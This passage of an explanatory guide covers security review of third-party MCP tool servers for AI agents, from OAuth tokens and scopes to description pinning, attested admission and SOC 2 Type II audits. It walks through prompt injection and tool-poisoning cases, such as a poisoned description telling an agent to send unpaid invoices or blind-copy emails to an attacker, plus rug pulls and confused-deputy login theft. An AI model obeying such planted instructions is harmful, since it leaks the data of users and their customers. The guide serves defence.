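# Security review and certification of third-party tool servers for AI agents

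## Tool servers and the decision to approve one

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take actions as well as write text. To look up a customer or send a message, the agent calls a tool, which is a function that other software carries out. A tool server is a program that offers agents tools or data to read, and the company that runs it is usually not the one that makes the agent. Agents most often reach tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic. Any AI application that follows the standard can list the tools of any MCP server and call them without custom programming. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project that maintains it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

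An imaginary vendor hosts a customer-records service and offers its customers' agents three tools through a tool server. `search_contacts` finds people in the records, `update_contact` changes an entry, and `send_email` writes to a contact. A sales company wants to connect this server to the AI assistant its staff already use, and someone has to decide whether to allow it.

### How an agent uses a server

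Three pieces of software are involved: the host, the client and the server. The host is the AI application that runs the agent, such as the Claude desktop app or the code editor Cursor. For each server, the host starts a client, a small component that connects only to that server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security rules and asking users for consent, while servers stay as simple as possible.

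Suppose a salesperson connects the customer-records server. She picks it from a catalogue or pastes in its address, logs in to her account with the vendor, and agrees to the permissions the server requests. The login normally uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program certain named permissions ("scopes") without giving it her password. Until July 2026, the client and server then began with a handshake and maintained a session. The current version of the protocol dropped both, so each request is now independent and includes the protocol version and the client's identity.

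The client requests the list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. The server may add annotations, which are its own declarations about a tool, such as that it only reads data. The entry for `search_contacts` might consist of the sentence "Find a contact by name or company" and a schema with a single text field. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows this list to change over time. The list may also vary with the requester's permissions, so a reviewer who logs in with a restricted test account may see fewer tools than the salesperson will.

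Next, the host puts the descriptions and the salesperson's request for a bakery's phone number into the model's context, which is the text the model works from. The model compares the request with the descriptions and produces a call with the name `search_contacts` and the argument "bakery". No person chooses the tool. Under the protocol, a person "should" always be able to refuse a call, and the host "should" show the inputs before sending them. In a technical standard, "should" marks a recommendation, while "must" marks a binding rule.

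The client sends the call, and the vendor's server runs its code against the records and returns a result as text or structured data. The client passes the result to the model, which either writes an answer or makes another call, perhaps to `send_email`. A server can also first request something, such as a confirmation from the user, and the client then repeats the call with the response attached.

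The designers did not want servers to read whole conversations or see into one another, so the host keeps the conversation and each server receives only what a call contains. But the model writes the calls, and it has access to the conversation, the results from other servers, and any file the user attached. The separation fails if the model puts more of this material into an argument than the call needs.

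### Local and remote servers

MCP began as a way to link tools on a single machine. Its first version, from November 2024, did not require authentication for servers on a network, and OAuth became the required framework only in March 2025 (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*). Local and remote servers are now both common, and they can access quite different things.

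A local server is a program on the user's own computer. The host starts it and exchanges messages with it directly, without a network. Unless restricted, the server runs with the same privileges as the host, so it can read the user's files, including stored keys, and run commands. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance therefore requires hosts with one-click installation to show the user the exact start-up command and get approval before running it. The guidance also recommends running the server in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with little access to files or the network.

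A remote server runs on its operator's machines and takes requests over the internet. It cannot open files on the salesperson's laptop, but it can reach the data its operator already stores, any account the user has linked to it, and whatever the model sends in its calls. The customer-records server can therefore reach a lot of data, since its vendor already holds the customer list. Many remote servers also connect to another company's service. Of the 119 servers with OAuth login that Zhou and colleagues could test from end to end, 81 connected to an outside platform on the user's behalf, so approving one server can mean approving a chain of companies.

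A malicious server may also be able to reach the user's own network through the client. During login, the client fetches several web addresses that the server supplies. If one points inside the company's network and the client doesn't check it, the client will make a request there that the server could not have made itself.

A reviewer can in principle read a local server's code and keep a fixed copy, because the code sits on the user's machine. The operator of a remote server can replace the code at any time, and outsiders usually see only the server's responses.

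### Prompt injection and tool poisoning

A language model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results as text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts carry the user's authority. Prompt injection is text from an outside source that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Suppose a stranger writes in the comments box of the enquiry form on the sales company's website that AI assistants should answer in rhyme, and the comment is saved in the customer records. Weeks later, the salesperson asks for that person's phone number, `search_contacts` returns the record, and the agent replies in verse. The vendor did nothing wrong, and its server returned the record she asked for.

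Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description or other metadata. The model reads a tool's description whether or not it calls the tool. If the description of `search_contacts` also asked for a weather forecast at the end of every reply, the agent might add one even in conversations unrelated to contacts. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. *MCP Security Notification* defines the attack as one in which the model sees the hidden instruction and the user does not. Users miss the instruction because many applications show them only a shortened description.

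The beta version of the *MCP Top 10*, from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, uses a broader definition of tool poisoning that also includes tampering with a tool's outputs. The narrower definition is more useful to an approver, because anyone can read a tool's description before approving the server. Outputs arrive only once the server is in use, and they may contain text written by anyone.

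A tool's description can change after the server is approved, so reading it once is not enough. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on a finance team that has built an agent to help with supplier invoices. The agent uses a third-party server that checks bank details, and the team's service owner approved that server without a separate security review. A developer later updates the server. The tool's name and user-facing summary stay the same, but its description now contains instructions to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to the agent's call. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent follows those instructions. The server returns a plausible answer, and the invoice data goes to the attacker.

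Microsoft names no victim and presents this as a pattern, based on techniques observed in use against company agents in 2026. The attack is hard to catch because the agent had permission for every step. The tool was on the approved list, the analyst was entitled to see the invoices, and the data went to a server the team had already cleared.

### Three questions for the approver

Whoever approves the customer-records server has three things to find out, and a good answer on one says little about the other two.

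Whether a vendor runs its company securely depends on such things as who on its staff can open customer records, how quickly people who leave lose their access, and whether anyone would notice a break-in. These are questions about the vendor as an organisation, and the answers would be much the same if it had never built an MCP server.

The next question is whether the particular server is safe as built. It should check who is calling, return only the records that this user may see, and have descriptions free of hidden instructions. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of servers that offered their tools without any login. Most were tests or demonstrations, but one, similar to the example, was a working customer-records system that its owner had intended for internal use. Anyone able to connect to it could query more than 5,000 records, with names, email addresses, phone numbers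 and physical addresses. A firm that vets its staff and looks after its laptops can still put such a server online.

The last question is how much harm the server could do in this deployment, which depends mostly on the customer. Microsoft notes that an injected instruction can slant the output of an assistant that only summarises, but can make an agent that is able to act take an action. The harm also depends on permissions. In Anthropic's products, the agent inherits the rights of the person who connects the account, so the same server exposes far more when that person is a sales director than when they are a trainee.

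The risk of approving a tool server may depend most on what else the agent can do at the same time. The software developer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a way to send information out. The maintainers of the standard discussed the idea in a March 2026 post, Model Context Protocol (2026), and concluded that risk is a property of the whole session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. A reviewer therefore cannot judge whether a tool that searches email is safe without knowing which other tools the agent will have.

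The customer-records server alone gives an agent all three abilities. `search_contacts` reads private data, the records contain text that strangers typed, and `send_email` can send data out. Disabling `send_email` removes the obvious way for data to leave, but this only helps if no other connected server can send it out.

A small deployment can make up for doubts about the program. For example, a team might sensibly try an unproven server on a test account full of invented contacts. Good code does less to make up for a risky deployment. A faultless server would still have delivered the stranger's request for rhymes, and a malicious stranger could have asked for the customer list.

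### Who decides, and on what evidence

The decision rarely falls to one person. The operator of a directory (a catalogue of tool servers) decides which servers to list. Anthropic runs a directory for connectors, its name for the links between its assistant Claude and outside services. Anthropic warns that even the higher of the directory's two review labels "isn't a security audit", and the developer can change the tools after the review. A directory operator can try out a server but doesn't know what a given customer keeps in its records or which other tools that customer's agents use. A user, or an owner of an organisation's account, can also add an unlisted server by entering its address. Anthropic explains that an unlisted server connects to Claude through the same protocol and the same kind of login as a listed one, but without the directory's review.

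An employer is better placed to judge the possible harm. Anthropic describes three steps for companies that use Claude: an account owner makes a connector available to the organisation, an owner decides which groups get it, and each member links their own account. Administrators can block the tools that write or delete data and leave only those that read it. Anthropic suggests that the person responsible for the data risk should approve any write permission. The sales company might give `search_contacts` to the whole department and `update_contact` to the few people who maintain the records, and require confirmation for every use of `send_email`.

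Microsoft has a stricter regime for its own staff. The owner of a server must declare what it does, what data it touches, how callers log in and where it runs. Reviewers then test the server before it joins the list from which teams choose. Anyone who connects to a server outside the list gets a reminder and a way to register it. Some parts of the scheme are still goals, including the automatic blocking of unknown servers.

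The individual user is the last to approve a server, by linking the account and confirming calls. For someone without an employer's controls, this is the only check apart from any directory review. It is a weak check against poisoned descriptions because many applications show users little of the description. Some companies grant access centrally through the system that manages staff logins, so employees don't link accounts themselves.

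Very few of the people deciding whether to approve a server will inspect the vendor's machines or read its code, so they rely on others' statements about the vendor or its server. An attestation is an independent examiner's signed opinion on a company's claims about itself. In a SOC 2 Type II report, for example, a licensed accountant judges whether the company's stated controls were suitably designed and worked over a set period. A certificate is a certifying body's declaration that a company or product met a published standard. A directory listing means that a server met the catalogue operator's conditions when the operator checked. A risk label is a grade or category that indicates how cautiously a user, an administrator or the host should treat a server or one of its tools.

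## What a review should check before the first call

Reviewers can decide what to check by listing the ways a tool server can cause harm, then asking what they could have noticed beforehand in each case. Several groups have published such lists since late 2025.

The longest list, *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), describes 38 threats. The researchers went through the protocol's specification and asked, at each point, what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust. They compared the results with older security frameworks, merged threats that had the same cause, and dropped any for which they found no documented attack. They then grouped the rest by the type of fix needed, so that all the threats that call for cleaning up tool descriptions, for example, are in one category. They counted laboratory demonstrations as documented attacks, so the list covers what attackers can do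 but doesn't measure how often they do it.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, lists 34 threats. Its contributors included staff of Anthropic, Google and IBM. Only seven of the threats are new with MCP, eight are older ones that MCP makes worse, and 19 are ordinary weaknesses of networked software, such as stolen login credentials. Someone who can assess a web service therefore already knows how to check for more than half of them. OWASP's beta top ten overlaps heavily with both lists and puts badly handled tokens and keys first. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025) gives advice for customers, including how to find servers safely and who in a company should approve them.

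A vendor can't satisfy these lists by citing a general AI standard. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) notes that the best-known ones, NIST's AI risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, do not yet cover MCP's risks in detail. All three authors work for companies that sell security products. A reviewer can't leave the work to software either. Shen and colleagues compared five security products against the 38 threats they list. According to their table, the products together cover ten of those threats, although their text gives a figure of up to 18.

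Eleven checks cover most of what a reviewer can assess by looking at a single server. A tool that passes them all can still be dangerous when combined with another server's tools.

### The operator and the API behind the server

MCP itself gives a host no proof of who runs a server. The server's certificate proves only that the server controls its web address. An attacker can therefore register a name that resembles a familiar one. Shen and colleagues give the example of `google-drive-connector` and `google_drive_connector`. A customer who picks the wrong one sends data to an unknown operator from the first call.

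The reviewer should take the server's address from the vendor's own documentation and confirm that the company named in the contract owns the domain. A catalogue entry is weaker evidence because some catalogues accept entries from anyone.

The operator should also own the API behind the server, the interface that programs use to reach the vendor's data. A server written by someone else might work perfectly, but its operator would hold the sales company's login tokens and see every customer record that passed through. The Coalition for Secure AI advises customers to choose servers that the service provider hosts itself, such as GitHub's own server for GitHub. An unofficial server also depends on its author continuing to maintain it. Many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

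### Login and tokens

After a user logs in, the client holds an access token, a string it sends with each request to show that the user authorized access. Most are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. If the customer-records server accepts calls without a token, or stores its tokens carelessly, a stranger can read the contacts without going through the AI agent.

MCP's login rules have become stricter since the first version, which required no authentication for servers on a network. In March 2025 the protocol adopted an optional login framework based on OAuth. The June 2025 revision required clients to specify which server a token was for, so that any other service could reject it. In November 2025 the protocol gained a built-in way to define scopes, which makes it easier to request narrow permissions. The July 2026 version removed sessions, and with them the session identifiers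 that attackers could steal or guess.

Even so, a server can comply with the protocol without requiring a login. In May 2026 the NSA pointed out that authorization was still optional, and that the core specification had no binding rules on when tokens expire or how a server revokes them. The reviewer has to test this, and can use a trial account to call the server with no token, an expired token, one issued for a different service, and one belonging to a user whose access an administrator has just removed. The server should refuse all four calls. The vendor should also say how long its tokens last and where it keeps them. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends short-lived tokens tied to a secret key on the client's machine, so that someone who steals only the token cannot use it.

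A review should look more closely at servers that connect to another company. Suppose `send_email` sends messages through the salesperson's mailbox at a separate mail company. The coalition wants the server to exchange the token it got from the client for a new one. The exchange leaves a record of who acted for whom. The server should not forward the client's token, because the mail company could not then tell who was acting.

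A server in this middle position can also become a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its legitimate access. Say the customer-records server identifies itself to the mail company by the same ID for all its users and clients. The salesperson approves the connection once, and the mail company stores a cookie in her browser to record her approval. Later she clicks an attacker's link, which starts a new request under the same ID but with the attacker's return address. The mail company finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker receives the code that unlocks her mailbox.

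To fix this, the server should show its own consent screen for each new client and accept only return addresses that exactly match those on file. The reviewer can link a second client to the same account and see whether the consent screen appears.

### Permissions, and the split between reading and writing

The more permissions a server holds, the more an attacker gains by taking it over. The NSA gives GitHub's MCP server as an example. Users gave it blanket access to act on their behalf in both private and public code, when a task might have needed only one project. Malicious tools could then copy material from a private project into a public one.

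The reviewer lists the permissions each tool needs and compares the list with the consent screen. For example, `search_contacts` needs permission to read contacts. If the screen also includes permission to manage invoices, which no tool needs, the vendor should explain the request or remove it. The reviewer can also refuse permission to send email and see whether searching still works.

A server's permissions tend to grow. Shen and colleagues describe a server that starts with read-only access, gains write access for a new feature, and keeps it after the feature is removed. They suggest that every grant expire, for instance after 90 days.

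A server should have separate tools for reading and writing. If the vendor had built a single tool, `manage_contacts`, with a field in which the model enters "search", "update" or "email", an administrator could only allow or block all three, and the host couldn't ask for confirmation of the risky actions alone. If it asked every time, users would soon stop reading the requests. Shen and colleagues outline an attack that exploits this habit, in which a note-taking server requests approval for harmless actions fifty times a day, then weeks later requests permission to delete everything.

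The example server separates its tools, but the reviewer still needs to confirm that `search_contacts` only reads. A read-only annotation is just the vendor's statement. Matching copies of the test records, taken before and after a series of searches, are better evidence.

### Descriptions and inputs

Tool descriptions can carry hidden instructions, so the reviewer should read the complete tool list exactly as the server sends it, not just the summary that the host displays. The reviewer should also check the names, titles and default values of input fields, because the model reads those too. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by the security company CyberArk in which a model obeyed instructions in a field that someone had added to the schema. Attackers can also write instructions in invisible Unicode characters, so the reviewer needs a program that reveals them.

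Any text in a tool's description that isn't about the tool itself is suspicious. Shen and colleagues give the example of a weather server whose description tells the model to send a hidden copy of every email to the attacker. The email tool belongs to a different server, which works as intended, and the logs show only an ordinary message. The sales company could have this problem even if its `send_email` tool is flawless, so its reviewer should read the descriptions of all the agent's servers together. Subtler descriptions just call the tool the most accurate or secure of its kind, so that the model picks it over others.

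The reviewer then compares the descriptions with what the tools do. Microsoft's reviewers test servers "like a client would", trying prompt injection on them and checking that destructive actions trigger a request for consent. For the customer-records server, a trial account filled with invented contacts is enough. Such tests cover only the server's behavior during the review.

A review should check how the server validates input. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that developers wrongly treat text from a language model as safe, when a model may rephrase a malicious input without removing the danger. If the vendor builds its database query by pasting the agent's search text into a command, a search that contains database code could return every contact in the table. The standard defence is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the search text to the database separately so that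 the database never runs the text as code.

A recent report from an outside security tester is good evidence of a server's security if it explicitly covers the MCP server as well as the vendor's website. With the vendor's permission, the reviewer can also send the server overlong text, stray punctuation, and numbers where the schema expects words. A sound server rejects such input with a short error message, while a raw database error suggests the input got further than it should have.

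The review should check the customer's own software just as carefully, because a server can attack it. In 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote, a widely used program that links AI applications to remote servers. A malicious server could send a login address containing commands, and mcp-remote would run them on the user's computer. The reviewer should record which client versions the approval covers.

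### Code, data and other customers

A server consists largely of other people's code, and an attacker who compromises one component reaches everyone who installs it. A vendor should be able to supply a software bill of materials, a list of every component in a program and its version. The reviewer compares this list with public databases of known flaws. With a local server, the reviewer can also check the developer's digital signature and lock each component to an exact version. The NSA recommends running servers locally where possible and putting their code through the organisation's strictest audit. The reviewer can check much less on a hosted server. The vendor may provide the bill of materials and even the source code, but the customer can't confirm that the server runs that code.

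Data retention is harder still to verify, because no test can show what happens to data after the server receives it. The customer has to rely on a written commitment, which should cover how long the vendor keeps the contents of calls, whether the vendor analyses them or trains models on them, and which other companies receive them. A reviewer can also check the tool schema for signs of excessive collection. If `search_contacts` had a required field for "the conversation so far", the server would be collecting far more than a search needs. Microsoft's own rule is that outside servers never get the full transcript.

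Isolation between customers matters whenever one server handles many customers, as the customer-records server does. The Coalition for Secure AI cites an isolation flaw at the software company Asana in May 2025 that may have exposed data across as many as 1,000 organisations.

The reviewer can test isolation between customers with two trial accounts, creating a contact in one and trying to retrieve it from the other, by name and by record number. Cached search results need a separate test. If the server caches the results for "bakery" without recording whose they are, a second customer who runs the same search could receive the first one's contacts. The reviewer may be able to expose this by running the same search from both accounts in quick succession.

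### Logs and an incident contact

MCP keeps no record of what agents do, so after an incident the customer has only the logs that the vendor and the host chose to write. The server can record which user called which tool, when, and with what input, but only the host can record what led the model to make the call. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore wants logs at both ends, including the prompt behind each call. In the weather server example, the vendor's log would contain a normal email, and only the host's log could link it to the poisoned description.

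A reviewer can make a few calls as two different users and ask the vendor for the matching log entries. However, detailed logs are another place from which customer data can leak. Microsoft keeps sensitive content out of its logs by default.

The last check is whether anyone responds when something goes wrong. Microsoft lists a server in its internal catalogue only after the owner has named someone on call and written emergency instructions. The sales company should get a security contact and a contractual deadline for reporting breaches, and should send the contact a test message before approving the server. The company also needs its own way to cut the server off, because a leak may start at night or on a holiday.

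### Grounds for refusal

Few servers will pass every check. A defect should rule out a server if the sales company can do nothing about the harm. The company can block `send_email` itself, for example, but it cannot repair a server that mixes up customers' records. A reviewer of the customer-records server might apply this rule as follows.

| Check | Refuse if | Accept with a condition if |
|---|---|---|
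| Operator and API | An unrelated developer runs the server | A contractor hosts it and the vendor takes responsibility in the contract |
| Login and tokens | The server answers without a valid token | Tokens last for weeks, but the company can revoke them at once |
| Scopes | Searching requires permission to manage the whole account | One scope covers all contact data, and the company blocks the tools it doesn't need |
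| Reading and writing | `search_contacts` changes records | Annotations are missing, and the company classifies the tools itself |
| Descriptions | The text gives the model instructions about other tools | The wording is vague and the vendor agrees to correct it |
| Input validation | Search text can alter the database query | Error messages are untidy but reveal no data |
| Code and components | The vendor leaves a serious known flaw unrepaired | The vendor won't show its code but shares an outside test report |
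| Retention and sharing | The vendor will not say who receives the data | The vendor keeps call contents for a short, stated period |
| Isolation | One trial account can read another's contacts | Customers share a database, and the vendor supplies tests of the separation |
| Logs | Entries do not identify the user | The vendor supplies entries only on request, and the host keeps its own log |
| Incident contact | Nobody answers the test message | Support works office hours only, and the company can disconnect the server itself |

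### Keeping an approval valid

These checks describe the server only as it is on the day of the review. The NSA notes that a server that users already trust can often gain new abilities or reach new data without anyone's approval. It cites a demonstration of what security researchers call a "rug pull", in which a malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use.

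The main defence is pinning, which means recording the approved tool descriptions and refusing anything that differs. It works as follows:

1. The reviewer downloads the full entry for each tool, including the description, the input schema and the annotations. They use an account with the same permissions as the future users, since the list can vary with permissions.
2. Software puts each entry into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and uniform spacing. Otherwise a harmless reshuffle would look like a change.
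3. The software computes a hash of each entry. A hash is a short string calculated from the text, and changing even one letter of the text produces a different string. It stores the hashes with the server's address and the date of approval.
4. Whenever the host downloads the tool list, it computes the hashes again and compares them with the stored ones before the model sees any of the text.
5. If a hash matches, the tool is available as usual. If it doesn't, or if the tool is new, the host blocks the tool and shows a reviewer the old and new versions.

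If someone edits the description of `search_contacts` to ask for a weather forecast in every reply, the hash changes and the model never reads the added text. The hash has to be compared at every download, because a single check at the start of the day would miss a description that changes at noon.

The security company Trail of Bits offers free software of this type, described in its *Model Context Protocol*. The software uses "trust on first use", meaning it records what the server sends the first time and requires manual approval of any update. This is convenient, but a description that was malicious from the start becomes the approved version unless someone reads it. Microsoft compares each tool with a version that its reviewers have approved, and blocks the call if they differ. It is working towards pausing only the high-risk actions instead, and resuming them after a new review.

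The main drawback is false alarms. Vendors correct spelling mistakes and add examples, and each edit blocks a tool that staff may need. Hashing every tool separately limits the disruption, because an edit to `update_contact` then leaves `search_contacts` working. But a reviewer who gets ten trivial changes a week may start approving them without reading them, just as users do with confirmation requests.

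### What pinning cannot detect

Pinning covers only the text that a server sends about its tools. Suppose an intruder at the vendor changes the program behind `send_email` to copy each message to a second address. The name, description and schema stay the same, so every hash matches and the host lets the calls through.

With a local server, the customer can also hash the program and refuse to start a version that differs. This catches most changes, although some programs download part of their code while running. With a remote server, the customer has no program to hash and sees only the responses, which can stay exactly the same even if the server starts secretly copying messages.

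The sales company could repeat its approval tests on a schedule, for instance by searching for the same invented contact and sending a message to its own mailbox each week. This would reveal careless changes, such as a search that starts returning extra fields, but not the secret copy. An intruder could also avoid detection by leaving the test account alone.

Remote attestation could in principle show a client that a hosted server is running the code that was reviewed. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's operator can't reach, and sign a measurement of the code they loaded. A client could compare this measurement with that of the reviewed version and withhold its tokens if the two differ. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends this for servers with many customers "when possible". The vendor has to run its server this way, someone has to have reviewed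 the measured code, and each update needs a new review and measurement. Attestation also doesn't fix flaws in the approved code. For most hosted servers, the customer therefore depends on the vendor's own rules about who may change the program and who checks the changes.

### Attested admission

Pinning applies to a server that someone has already chosen to trust. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes a way for a host to verify that decision automatically. Metere's company, Enclawed, sells the software and wanted its agent to use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without having access to every tool Google offers. The design works on top of MCP without changing its messages.

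The server publishes a document, called a clearance, at a fixed web address. The clearance names the server and its publisher and states the highest sensitivity level of data the server may handle. Someone with the authority to vouch for the server signs the clearance. The levels are ranked, for example public (0), internal (1), confidential (2) and restricted (3). A server cleared to level *s* may handle data that requires level *r* only if rank(*s*) ≥ rank(*r*). If the customer-records server is cleared for confidential data, it may receive internal data but not restricted data.

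The host keeps a pinned trust root, which is a list of the signers it accepts and the levels each may vouch for. In the strict version of the software, nobody can change this list after start-up. The host downloads the clearance and checks that its signer is on the list, that the signer's key has not expired, and that the signer may vouch for the stated level. It then verifies the signature, compares the levels and, if the clearance names permitted web addresses, confirms that the server is at one of them. The host refuses the server if any check fails.

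Admitting a server doesn't permit the use of all its tools. The host has a closed list of permitted tools for each server and refuses calls to any others before any data leaves. The sales company could list `search_contacts` and `update_contact` and leave out `send_email`. A prompt injection might cause the model to call `send_email`, but the host would not pass on the call. Every decision goes into an audit log in which each entry depends on a hash of the previous one, so later tampering can be detected. A more permissive version of the software only warns about a failed clearance, but it still enforces the tool list.

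Metere tested the design mainly on simulated servers. In the hand-built tests, the host refused all 31 disguised tool names and all 12 invalid clearances, and accepted the two valid ones. A small language model, Llama 3.2, then produced 27,025 different tool names and 14,378 forged clearances, and the host refused every one.

These large numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. A program that accepts only exact matches with a short list will refuse any other name, and nobody can forge a signature without the signer's private key. The tests mostly show that the software has no obvious bugs. They did find a bug in an earlier version, which accepted a genuine clearance from the wrong web address, and Metere fixed it.

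Enclawed was also run once against Google's real Gmail server. The host forwarded a permitted tool call and blocked one that was not on the tool list. Google publishes no clearance, so Enclawed used its own signed file instead. The run therefore tested the tool list on a live server, but not the clearance.

Metere acknowledges much of what the scheme leaves out. The scheme does not stop an admitted server from misusing a permitted tool, and it does not inspect the data in a call. If a tool's description or schema changes after admission, separate monitoring software has to detect the change. A clearance has no expiry date of its own and cannot be cancelled quickly if a signer's key is stolen. A more basic limit is that a signature proves who vouched for a server, but its value depends on how thoroughly that person checked the server. The sales company would still need someone to carry out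 the eleven checks, or a signer it trusts to have done so.

For clearances to be widely used, people would also have to agree on a format, so Metere wants them to become an optional part of MCP. One of his two methods for delivering them relies on the opening handshake, which MCP dropped in July 2026, a month after the paper's date. The other method uses a fixed web address and doesn't need the handshake.

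### When to review again

The host can detect some reasons for a new review: a new tool, a change to a pinned entry, or a request for a scope that the reviewer did not approve. It should block the tool until someone has reviewed the change. This review can usually be short. A reworded description needs to be reread and perhaps tested with a few calls, while a new tool that deletes contacts also requires another check of permissions and confirmation.

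The customer will learn of other events only if the vendor announces them or the customer watches for them, such as a new owner, a new hosting company, different retention terms, a security breach or a newly published flaw in a component. The contract should require the vendor to report the events it knows about. The customer can itself monitor the server's domain, because an attacker who buys an expired domain takes over the address that every client already trusts.

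The sales company's own decisions can also invalidate an approval. It might connect a second server that reads web pages, open `update_contact` to the whole department, or stop asking for confirmation before `send_email` runs. Switching to a different AI model can also invalidate the approval. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that some developers rely on the model to use powerful tools sensibly, and a weaker replacement may lack the safeguards they expected.

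A remote server's code can change without visible sign, so an approval also needs an expiry date. The coalition recommends regular re-certification but sets no interval. The sales company might reasonably let an approval last a year for a server that only searches made-up contacts in a trial account, and three months for one that sends email to real customers.

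## How a SOC 2 Type II examination is scoped and carried out

The sales company cannot watch the vendor's programmers, so it doesn't know who can change the program behind `send_email` or whether anyone reviews the changes. Vendors often answer such questions with a SOC 2 Type II report, an accountant's opinion on the vendor's controls, which are the rules, routines and settings it uses to limit risks. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of examinations that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) established in 2011.

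### An opinion from a licensed accountant

Only US-licensed certified public accountants (CPAs) can issue a SOC 2 report. Many vendors prepare for the examination with software that collects evidence from their systems, but most companies that sell this software are not CPA firms and can't issue the report themselves, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*. The vendor does not have to be in the US. An auditor in Tampa, Florida, signed ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), which covers a hosting company in Manchester, England.

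A SOC 2 report is an attestation, in which the accountant judges whether management's written claims are correct "in all material respects". This wording allows for errors too small to affect a reader's decisions. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA awards no certificate at the end, and accountants never use the word "compliance" in these examinations. The automation company Zapier nonetheless tells customers that its MCP product "operates under Zapier's SOC 2 Type II certification". A customer has to check the report to see whether the auditor examined that product.

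The auditor restricts the full report to readers who understand the service, such as customers, prospective customers and regulators, and vendors may ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement first. A vendor might instead offer a SOC 3 report, which contains the auditor's opinion but no detailed account of the tests. A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect customers' financial accounts. The sales company should therefore ask for the SOC 2 report by name.

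### Type I and Type II

A Type I report covers the design of controls on a single date. *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers the controls of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as of 1 August 2025. The auditor concluded that the controls were suitably designed on that date, provided that they worked, but did not test whether they did.

A Type II report adds that test, over a period of months. ANS Group's 2025 report covers the twelve months to 31 July 2025 and lists each test and its result. Suppose the customer-records vendor requires a second programmer to approve every change to its software. For a Type I report, the auditor could read the rule and check that the approval system exists. For a Type II report, the auditor would also pick changes from throughout the period and look for the approvals. (The AICPA writes "Type 1" and "Type 2", but the meaning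 is the same.)

### The trust services criteria

The auditor judges the controls against a published list of requirements, the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). They fall into five categories:

- Security is the protection of information and systems against unauthorized access, disclosure and damage.
- Availability concerns whether customers can reach and use the service. The criteria set no minimum level of performance.
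- Processing integrity means that processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized. For example, `update_contact` should change the right entry, and only once.
- Confidentiality is the protection of any information the vendor has agreed to keep confidential, from the time it receives the information until it disposes of it.
- Privacy applies only to personal information, and includes telling people what the vendor collects and letting them correct it.

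Security is the only category that every SOC 2 report must include, according to the accounting firm Crowe in *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report*. The AICPA's own text allows an auditor to report on any category alone, but the auditor always applies the security criteria, because these are the "common criteria" that also form part of the criteria for each of the other four categories. ANS Group chose security alone, while ContractPod Technologies' *Type 2 SOC 2* (2024) also covers availability and confidentiality. If the customer-records vendor chose security alone, its auditor would not apply the additional criteria for confidential data.

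The 33 common criteria fall into nine groups, CC1 to CC9. The first five groups come from a general framework for running a well-controlled company. CC1 covers ethics, board oversight and staff competence. CC2 covers communication inside and outside the company, and CC3 covers risk assessment. CC4 covers checks on whether controls work, and CC5 covers the choice of controls and the policies that put them into practice. The other four groups are more relevant to a tool server.

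CC6, which covers access, requires the vendor to identify users before letting them in, give them only the access their role requires, and remove it when they no longer need it. It also covers locked server rooms, the disposal of old equipment, data in transit, defences against outsiders, and malicious software. According to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), guidance added in 2022 encourages companies to consider every type of account, including the service accounts that programs use. A tool server might well use such an account to reach the customer database. The same revision recommends removing departing staff's access even before they return their laptops, according to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*.

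CC7 covers monitoring and incident response. The vendor has to look for new weaknesses and unusual activity in its systems, decide whether an unusual event is a security incident and, if it is, contain the damage and recover. At the customer-records vendor, one control might be an alert when one account retrieves thousands of contacts in a night. The auditor would check that the alert exists and that someone followed it up.

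CC8 is a single criterion on change management. The company must authorize, document, test and approve changes to its software, infrastructure, data and procedures. ANS Group listed more than a dozen controls under it, including:

- a restricted list of people who can put changes into the live system
- review of code by a colleague
- an email alert when live code changes
- a separate environment for testing
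- a way to restore the previous version

A customer of a hosted server can't check any of this from outside. The 2022 guidance adds that nobody should approve or test their own work.

CC9 covers business disruption and supplier risk. If `send_email` relies on a separate mail company, the vendor should assess that company before using it and periodically afterward. ANS Group's auditor checked that suppliers were assessed yearly and inspected a sample of completed questionnaires.

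The AICPA illustrates each criterion with "points of focus", which describe what a good control might cover. They are not mandatory, so two vendors can meet CC6 with quite different controls. The 2022 revision changed only these points, and the 2017 criteria remain in force. According to the compliance-software company Secureframe, the AICPA has proposed replacement criteria that would apply to examinations beginning on or after 31 December 2027.

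### What management chooses

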